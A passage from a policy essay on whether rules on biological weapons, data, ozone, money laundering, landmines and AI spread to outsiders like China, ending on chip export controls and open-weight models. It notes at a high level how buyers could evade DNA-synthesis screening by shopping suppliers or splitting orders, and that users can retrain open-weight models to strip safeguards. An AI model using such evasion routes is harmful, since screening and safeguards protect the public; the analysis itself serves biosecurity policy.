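From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare their relevant laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The Biopreparat visits partly support the first objection, since the visitors could not get an admission. But they learned enough to stop believing the official account, which other governments had not managed to do in the previous decade.

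Talks on verification resumed after a 2022 conference set up a working group. The group decides by consensus and has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text of its report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events. Even full agreement on the report would not create inspections. On verification, delegates were still discussing what a further working group should consider and whether anything it produced could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about that wording. Iran and Russia, not China, had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions.

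Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were privately wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thought the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but after more than fifty years it still has no way to check whether they comply.

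### The Australia Group and China's matching list

One of the hardest disputes in Geneva concerns exports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials and those that want to keep the right to refuse sales. Much of the resentment concerns the Australia Group, a supplier regime that China has never joined. Australia convened it in 1985 after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly from ingredients sold by Western companies. Its controls first covered chemicals, and it added germs, toxins and laboratory equipment in the early 1990s. Members agree on common lists of controlled goods, but each decides on licences under its own law.

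In October 2002, shortly before President Jiang Zemin visited George W. Bush's ranch in Texas, China published its own export controls on biological agents and equipment. They closely resemble the Australia Group's lists. The equipment controls are better evidence of copying than the controls on agents. China chose much the same kinds of fermenters, separators and freeze-dryers and described them in similar terms, though there is no biological reason why those kinds in particular should need a licence. The similarity between the lists of agents proves little, because anthrax and plague are dangerous everywhere and any competent list would include them.

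China had several reasons to borrow the lists. They were public and ready to use, and Chinese exporters already met them when dealing with Western firms. American sanctions on Chinese companies had also put pressure on Beijing to publish a list, and the timing suggests that it wanted to have one to show Bush. The resemblance is good evidence that a closed group can write a standard that a major outsider later adopts. It is weaker evidence that the outsider will follow the standard, since Washington went on penalising Chinese firms for chemical sales after 2002.

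China adopted the list without accepting the group's right to restrict trade. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution criticising undue limits on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. It has since become a biotechnology supplier with secrets of its own. Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, reported in October on a draft Chinese policy to ban or restrict exports of important biomedical technologies, including certain gene therapies and platforms for "gain-of-function" work, which gives a pathogen new abilities. The draft appeared while Washington was tightening its own rules on deals involving Chinese biotechnology, so commercial rivalry probably motivated it at least as much as fear of weapons did.

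### A code from Tianjin and Baltimore

Chinese scientists helped write a different kind of norm, a code of conduct for biologists, from the beginning. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code, based on a draft by experts at Tianjin University, to the BWC's members. It remained mainly a Chinese project until January 2021, when the Tianjin group began rewriting it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) says that both the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department supported the work. The Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* page also lists the State Department as the supporter of the American side's project.

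The three institutions held two online workshops that spring, with more than 20 scientists. Counts of the countries involved range from 15, on the Johns Hopkins page, to 21, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021). The workshops produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles on matters such as ethics, training, research management and the publication of risky findings. The signatories of the InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) included Depei Liu, a Chinese geneticist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. At the time, the two governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19.

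The guidelines are voluntary. Laboratories and governments can use whichever elements suit them, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken the guidelines or even adopted them. Endorsements are better documented than use, since there seems to be no public count of the institutions that have changed their rules as a result.

China has tried to have the BWC's members endorse the guidelines, with little success. At the August 2026 session the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, CBW Events reports. Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of them, and China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The State Department had helped to develop the guidelines five years earlier, but that joint work did not protect them when the two governments' relations later affected the talks. The guidelines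 had not become stricter, so American attitudes to China are a likelier explanation for the proposed deletion than their content.

### The gene-edited babies

Another jointly made norm failed a harder test. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the American academies and Britain's Royal Society co-hosted a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had broadly agreed.

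In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work almost immediately. Chinese guidance already forbade it, but the penalties were weak. Prosecutors could not charge him under the summit's conclusion, but a court found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics-review documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

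At Biopreparat a government secretly broke its own promise, whereas here one scientist ignored a position that his country's leading academy had helped to set, and the academy had no authority over him. Including China in the 2015 summit did not prevent the experiment, but excluding China would hardly have made it less likely.

China then wrote the prohibition into its criminal code, which since March 2021 has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting edited embryos in serious cases. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), which took effect in May 2026, covers new biomedical technologies in general. Researchers must now pass scientific and ethical reviews and register a clinical study with the health ministry, which can halt the study. Routine use on patients needs the ministry's approval.

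The summit doesn't deserve much credit for these laws, because the scandal had embarrassed Beijing badly enough to explain them. Still, Chinese scientists could criticise He by a standard their own academy had helped set, and legislators did not have to present the ban as a foreign demand. The case suggests that a country can adopt a norm more easily if it helped write it, but that someone with the power to punish violations still has to adopt it.

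### How a company checks a DNA order

Biologists can order genes online from companies that assemble the DNA and mail it to them. These companies are therefore well placed to stop someone who wants to build a pathogen, including one designed with AI. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) note in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no rules for these companies.

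A careful provider makes up to three checks:

1. **The sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It looks at the protein the DNA would produce as well as the DNA itself, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.
2. **The customer.** If the software finds a match, staff check who is ordering and why. They may ask for the name of a biosafety officer, a research plan or earlier publications.
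3. **The follow-up.** If doubts remain, the company holds or refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

The checks can miss a new design that resembles nothing in the database. They also flag harmless genes from dangerous organisms, and staff must review these false alarms by hand. Companies that skip the checks can therefore charge less and deliver faster.

Protection depends on the weakest participant, because a malicious buyer can choose the supplier. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, companies that screen voluntarily account for roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity. Suppose that each company the buyer tries has an 80% chance of refusing the order. As with CoCom's suppliers, the chance of finding one that accepts rises quickly with the number tried, to 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. A buyer who finds out in advance which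 companies don't screen needs only one attempt. Refusals would help more if companies told each other about them, since the later suppliers would then be on guard.

Screening looks much less common when measured by number of companies instead of capacity. Only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Both figures can be true if large companies screen and most small ones don't, or don't say so. Membership of a screening group doesn't guarantee effective screening either. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers. Thirty-six shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International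 Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group for screening. Bringing in every supplier would achieve little if the standard stayed that loose.

### Which Chinese companies screen

China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Two of the best known, BGI and GenScript, have joined the industry consortium, whose members promise to check both orders and customers. No Chinese law specifically requires these checks. The 2021 Biosecurity Law requires government bodies to monitor items that could be used for bioterrorism, and Beijing could base a screening rule on that provision.

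Zhang (2025), of Tianjin University, surveyed the Chinese industry in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* and found that practices varied widely. Some companies checked sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA, while others checked only those of 200 or more. Some updated their databases once a year. Companies applied low standards to domestic orders and high standards to foreign ones. Foreign expectations have apparently influenced how Chinese companies screen orders from abroad, but they haven't protected anyone from a dangerous order placed inside China. Very low profit margins made the companies wary of mandatory screening.

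Other governments have only recently moved towards binding rules, and none of those in the table yet requires every supplier to screen.

| Place | Position in 2026 | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Would bind suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines |
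| New Zealand | Proposed Gene Technology Bill | Would bind suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in 2024 | Nobody, since compliance is voluntary |
| China | No specific screening requirement | Nobody, apart from the voluntary promises of consortium members |

The American policy is the most developed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that a federal standards agency has tested. Private laboratories can still buy from anyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That could work on GenScript, which sells internationally, but it gives a small company with only Chinese customers no reason to change.

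Some Chinese researchers also object to adopting the American system as it stands. In *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), all at Tianjin University, point out that screening platforms built on US guidance check customers against American export-control lists. A Chinese university on those lists could fail the check even if its order is harmless. They want China to build its own system and help write international standards. Restraining suppliers requires China's cooperation, but China has a reason to refuse if the same software also denies technology to Chinese buyers. The list of dangerous sequences would be much easier to share if it were separate from the list of disfavoured customers.

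Christine Wormuth, the head of NTI, wants biosecurity high on the agenda of the new US-China talks on AI safety. ChinaTalk recommends screening DNA orders and advises against taking the proposal to the BWC, where it would get caught up in disputes over verification and sovereignty. Under its proposal, each government would require its suppliers to screen orders and would publish the share of the market covered. This would require little trust between the two governments, because screening makes a country safer even if its rival does not screen. Screening would also give some protection against open-weight models that provide dangerous biological advice, since a digital design still has to be made into physical DNA.

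The proposal has a gap that separate national rules can't close. A buyer can split an order among suppliers in several countries so that no company sees enough of it to become suspicious. Catching that would require Chinese and American authorities to tell each other about suspicious customers, but ChinaTalk expects both to keep such cases to themselves at first.

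## When outsiders adopted rules they did not write

China's 2002 controls on biological equipment closely followed the Australia Group's lists. This is one of several cases in which a government adopted rules written without it. If outsiders did this reliably, like-minded countries could write strict AI rules now and wait for China to follow.

### From the OECD to the G20 in 18 days

On 22 May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD's principles on AI. According to an OECD presentation, they were the OECD's 36 members and six others, including Brazil and Argentina. China and Russia were not among them (The Japan Times, 2019). Both belong to the G20, whose ministers met in Japan on 9 June and attached principles drawn from the OECD's to their joint statement. Six of the G20's 19 member countries had not adopted the OECD principles.

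The G20 ministers barely changed the OECD's wording, but they did change how far governments committed themselves. The annex to the G20's statement (2019) keeps all five principles, including the line that those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The OECD text contains principles, addressed mainly to the people and organisations behind AI systems, and recommendations to governments, such as investing in research and working together in the OECD. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations. China therefore endorsed the advice to developers but merely acknowledged the advice to governments. The ministers also called the principles non-binding and added passages about developing countries.

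Agreeing required almost nothing of China, which is probably why it agreed. Eight days later, an expert committee under its science ministry published eight AI principles of its own. They cover fairness, privacy and safety, but not democratic values. The committee had probably drafted most of them before the G20 met. It is hard to name anything China did differently because of the G20 text. Its police went on using face recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, which doesn't fit a principle of non-discrimination.

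### A European law in Chinese form

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the standard example of the Brussels effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term, applied it both to companies that follow EU rules everywhere and to governments that copy those rules into their own law.

Companies responded to the GDPR differently. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to its American terms, so the law did not apply to them.

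China copied much of the GDPR in its Personal Information Protection Law, passed in August 2021. The law's requirements for companies closely resemble the GDPR's, but its requirements for the state are much less similar.

| Provision | GDPR | China's 2021 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign companies | Covers those that sell to people in the EU or monitor them | Covers those that sell to people in China or analyse their behaviour |
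| Individual rights | To see, correct, delete and transfer one's data | Much the same |
| Automated decisions | People can object to important decisions made by software alone | People can demand an explanation and refuse such decisions |
| Largest fine | €20 million or 4% of annual turnover, whichever is higher | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Supervision | Independent authorities | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet |
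| State surveillance | National security lies outside the law; separate rules cover the police | Covers state bodies, but they need not notify people if that would hinder their duties |

The Chinese law also allows cameras and face recognition in public places for public security. Europe exempts its security services too, but nobody in China has power over the police comparable to that of European courts, which can rule against governments. The EU's top court, for example, has struck down rules that made phone companies keep everyone's records.

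China passed the law without pressure from the EU. Chinese people were angry about fraud and stolen data, and the government wanted more control over its technology companies. European law offered ready-made tools for both. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration used this law and two others to fine Didi, a ride-hailing company, about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). There is no sign that state surveillance shrank.

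So the form of the law travelled, along with the part of its purpose that suited Beijing, which was protecting people from companies.

### Paying outsiders to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed outsiders' conduct far more. It has stopped 99% of world production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The most important of these were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

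Developing countries played little part in the early negotiations over the Montreal Protocol. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that the original agreement required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and gave developing countries ten more years. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, to stop production from moving there.

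Part of the pressure on outsiders came through an accounting rule:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A member that made 100 tonnes, imported none and exported 20 had a consumption of 80 tonnes. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If this member sold its 20 tonnes to a country outside the treaty, its consumption counted as 100 tonnes, and it had to make deeper cuts at home. That gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

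Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, used interviews with officials to reconstruct the debate inside China's government over joining the Montreal Protocol. The chemical ministry feared that its newly built plants would close, and the planning commission thought the treaty would slow growth. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join because treaty members would not buy refrigerators containing CFCs from a non-member. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until rich countries promised money and technology. China and India lobbied together for a fund, which the members created in London in June 1990.

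China ratified the revised treaty in June 1991, and India followed in 1992. By the 1991 members' meeting, 17 countries had joined since the London agreement, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

The timing suggests that payment mattered more than the trade limits. Those limits had been in the treaty since 1987 without bringing in China or India, which could make the chemicals themselves and might have traded with other outsiders. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the dominant incentive, and Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the fund and the transfer of technology. But the trade limits took effect in stages and were only starting to do harm when China joined, so nobody can cleanly separate their effect from the fund's. The limits may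 also have reduced how much rich countries had to pay. By early 1999 those countries had paid about $847 million into the fund, a modest sum for closing down an industry in most of the world.

The fund kept some influence over China after it joined, because a country that missed the treaty's procedural requirements could not get money. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, changed its methods and then met the treaty's freeze on CFCs in 1999. The arrangement also had perverse effects, because developing countries could legally increase production during their extra ten years, knowing that the fund would help pay to close the plants later. By 1997 China made 34% of the world's ozone-damaging chemicals, partly because rich countries had stopped. In 1996 it asked for money to convert one plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's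 committee then barred such payments. India complained of getting too little money. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out that it expected to cost the fund $2 billion.

A later breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down and the emissions fell. Outsiders could detect the breach without inspecting factories because the gas drifts to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan.

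China did not write the Montreal Protocol, and it refused to join until the members added the fund, whose governing committee gives developing countries half the seats. At the same London meeting, the members also strengthened the treaty by replacing the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 for rich countries. That fits Gilligan's view that a treaty can become both broader and stricter if its members have different obligations.

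Cheap substitutes for CFCs made it much easier for countries to adopt the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the main American CFC producer, announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives within five years if governments gave it the right incentives. By contrast, a government that gives up a frontier AI model cannot buy an equivalent substitute.

### Banks as enforcers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has got outsiders to change their laws without paying them. The G7 founded it in 1989, with 16 members, to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. Most governments had no part in writing its standards. But regional bodies covering more than 200 economies require their members to follow them, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022). China was an outsider until it became a full member in 2007.

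FATF puts pressure on countries mainly by naming them in public. Assessors rate each country's laws, and a country with enough failing ratings gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF lists it publicly, usually on the "grey list", which the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) updated in June. Grey-listing does not require anyone to stop doing business with the country.

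The political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks enforce the FATF's standards. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, so many banks use the FATF list to decide who is risky. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Local banks then press their government to pass the laws that will get the country off the list.

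Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) tested both halves of the argument. She compared countries' quarterly cross-border lending figures from 2010 to 2015 when they were on the list and when they were not. Lending was about 14% lower when they were listed. She also looked at how soon countries made financing terrorism a crime in the way FATF demanded.

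Morse gave the results in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. After 60 months about 25% of unlisted countries had a strong law, compared with almost 100% of listed ones. The listed countries had started further behind, since none had such a law in 2009, when about 20% of the never-listed countries did. She also said listed countries were eight times likelier to adopt a strong law. That looks inconsistent with 100% against 25%, but it makes sense if the eight refers to the rate of adoption in any given month. If 75% of unlisted countries still lack the law after 60 months, the share of listed countries that still lack it should be:

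0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

About 90% would then have adopted it, which is close to what she found.

The evidence about lending is weaker than the evidence about laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran Morse's analysis. Her model had dropped every observation with missing data for any control variable, such as inflation, which left only 10 of the 47 listed countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls and included all 47, they could no longer distinguish the effect of listing from zero. They found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds either.

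A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), does find a cost. It looked for sudden changes around the date FATF published each decision, and estimates that grey-listing reduces money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of its quarterly GDP. Only 40% to 70% of the loss comes back after the country leaves the list.

Even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, fear of losing access to banks could have been enough to make governments act. FATF also told each listed government exactly which gaps to close, which may have helped as much as the threat did. Either way, listing very probably changed the laws, but it is much less clear that it reduced crime. Zerden notes that Morse did not test whether FATF's rules reduce the flow of illegal money, and Morse acknowledges this gap.

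The list also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Morse said that Vanuatu and Nauru, two Pacific island states, each went through a period when no foreign bank would serve them. FATF's critics ask why a poor country with little financial crime should have to adopt the full set of laws.

FATF's record provides little evidence about how a country as large as China would respond. By 2025 FATF had never listed the United States, China, Japan or Germany, though it does not simply punish America's rivals, since at least 18 official US allies have appeared on the list. Morse found that Germany, which was safe from listing, adopted a full terrorist-financing law more slowly than some listed countries. An AI version would also need companies to fill the banks' role. Insurers or cloud-computing firms might do so if regulators fined them for dealing with developers that skip safety tests.

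### Landmines and the Russian border

In 1997 Canada took talks on banning anti-personnel landmines out of the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a decision. That December, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China did not, and none of them has joined since.

The Mine Ban Treaty worked quite well for two decades without the United States and China. More than 50 countries had once made anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. The legal trade almost disappeared, although the American export ban dates from 1992, before the treaty. Members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The recorded number of people killed or injured each year fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though mine clearance and the end of several wars contributed to that fall. The United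 States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991, and China sends observers to the treaty's meetings and votes for UN resolutions that support it. Stigma seems to have influenced these outsiders, although they had little need of the mines in those years.

Russia laid anti-personnel mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send some to Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. All six countries border Russia, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use.

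More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, most of them far from Russia. But the withdrawals are the clearest evidence in these cases for Bessent's worry about rivals. A major producer stayed outside the treaty, and once it became a threat, the members with the most to fear from it left too.

### The EU's AI Act

In a 2022 report for GovAI, written while the EU was still drafting its AI law, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung examined whether the law would spread in the same way as the GDPR. They expected parts of it to spread both through companies and through other governments' laws. They thought large American firms selling "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would be especially likely to apply the EU's rules elsewhere. They reasoned that the earlier in development a company has to split its product in two, the more a separate European version costs.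 If a rule affects an early stage, such as the choice of training data, the company has to do most of the work twice, but if it affects only a label on the finished product, the company can make two versions cheaply.

Their forecast about high-risk systems remains untested. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but has since postponed the main date for its high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, as Tanner and colleagues reported. Companies have had little reason to follow rules abroad that they don't yet have to follow in Europe.

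Some governments copied the EU's idea of regulating AI by risk before the EU applied it. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. It sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" one. Brazil's Senate approved a bill that also sorts AI systems by risk. Others hesitated. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 and then postponed it, and Japan chose a law without penalties in 2025. The EU's delay makes it easier for such governments to wait.

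The Act's rules for general-purpose models reached developers sooner. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help them comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Siegmann and Anderljung would expect a rule that models be tested before release to spread, since a company that tests a model for Europe has tested it for everyone. But a company can also keep its product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta's licence for its new image-reading Llama models excluded developers based in the EU.

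China's rules resemble the EU's in places, but that does not prove China copied them. Chinese companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's transparency rules took effect, and China had narrower labelling rules in 2023, before the AI Act became law. Both China and the EU were worried about convincing fakes and may have chosen the same remedy independently.

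### What the successes had in common

The Montreal Protocol and FATF's grey list changed behaviour or law the most, and in both cases outsiders knew the penalty for refusing and how to end it. A country that joined the ozone treaty could sell refrigerators to members again, and one that passed the required laws could leave the grey list. Nordhaus's climate club relies on the same incentive, as did the American sanctions that extracted promises about missiles from China.

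Outsiders could also comply without giving up anything their rulers considered vital. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, the ozone fund covered part of the costs, and a law against terrorist financing is easy to pass. China accepted European-style data rules because it could do so without limiting its own surveillance, but it has stayed out of the landmine treaty, which would require it to give up a weapon.

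Governments behaved differently when others could check their compliance. Scientists could measure banned gases in the air, and FATF's assessors could read a country's laws. Nobody checked compliance with the G20's AI principles, so governments could endorse them without changing what they did.

These conditions come from a biased sample, because researchers and diplomats write far more about rules that spread than about those that didn't. Outsiders that are large enough can fight back, as China and the United States did in one case where a rule failed to spread. In January 2012 the EU began to charge every airline flying to or from Europe for its carbon emissions. Europe was a huge market and could fine airlines that refused to pay, so the rule seemed likely to spread. China forbade its airlines to take part and held up orders for Airbus planes, and the US Congress passed a law that let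 the government keep American airlines out of the scheme. That November the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

A hypothetical example shows how much the bias could matter. Suppose small groups of countries write 100 rules and outsiders adopt 20 of them. If scholars study 15 of the 20 adopted rules but only 8 of the other 80, the adoption rate in published cases will be 65%, compared with 20% for all the rules.

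## AI chips and open-weight models: what a producer outside the rules can do

China copied much of Europe's data law and eventually joined the ozone treaty, but other countries can't count on it to adopt an AI rule they write. How much harm it could do while it stays outside the rule depends on what the rule governs. A few other countries make the best AI chips and can withhold them without China's agreement. They can't withhold models in the same way, because Chinese companies build good ones and publish the weights.

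### Who can withhold a chip

Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands dominate key steps in making AI chips. Other tools and chemicals come from Japan and the United States. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it.

China has companies working on every step of making AI chips, but they are far behind on the hardest ones. According to Anthropic, they have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. A few companies in five places control the essential steps, so controls on AI chips have fewer potential leaks than CoCom's controls on machine tools had.

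The United States can also restrict chips made in other countries. Its foreign direct product rule requires a licence for certain chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia. American allies' controls on chipmaking machines are looser than the United States would like. Bills in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

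### What China may buy and rent

The United States bans sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's leading line of AI chips, to Chinese companies. The best chip they can buy is the older H200, which requires a licence. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

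Until that month, Chinese companies could often rent chips they weren't allowed to buy, because American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the ban by using data centres in other countries.

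Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance:

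total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H200s. That many chips, running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, would need about five months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, which is now almost two years old. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for research, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly. Chips in linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one large cluster over several sites.

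The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to measure the effect.

### How much computing power the controls cost China

China has between a tenth and a seventh of the world's AI computing power by the estimates given earlier. Those shares don't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. American companies also have far more AI revenue to spend on chips.

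Domestic production hasn't filled the gap. Huawei's output is already tiny compared with Nvidia's, and an analysis Anthropic cites projects that the ratio will halve in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow in that case. If Nvidia's tripled, for example, the ratio would halve even if Huawei's grew by half. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

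Leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is one of their main constraints. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Anthropic, which collected these statements, wants tighter chip controls, and the executives may want looser ones, but they agree that the controls hurt. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, also concludes that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

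There is no reliable total for smuggling, but single cases can be large. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 80,000 chips, roughly a hundred times the new rental threshold, or somewhat fewer after the cost of the other server parts.

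American and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that the US commerce department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 President Donald Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he did, enforcement was weak partly because of a lack of political will.

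Chinese companies have more computing power than China's national share implies, because smuggled chips can go uncounted and a chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers considerably, but haven't stopped them from building models that compete with American ones.

### How an open-weight release defeats a rule

Suppose a coalition requires developers to test every new model and to keep it private if it could help someone attack a power grid. A Chinese developer outside the coalition builds a similar model and publishes the weights. People in the coalition's countries download it within hours. Their copies remain even if the developer later deletes the file from its website. Users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, where no company sees what they ask.

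Some models may have few safeguards to remove. Anthropic cites an independent test from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than leading American models did. Users can also remove political restrictions. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the China analyst Samm Sacks made this point about Chinese censorship. A user in another country can therefore get an honest answer about Tiananmen because of the same openness that worries biosecurity experts.

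The size of the largest models offers some protection. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H200 chip has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take about ten of them. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which a government can regulate. But a well-funded criminal group could run the model itself, and smaller models run on a single computer.

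Without China, a rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of public hands works only until an open-weight model acquires it. How long that takes depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Stanford HAI found only a small American lead in March, and in May Anthropic put it at several months or more. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, came close to leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

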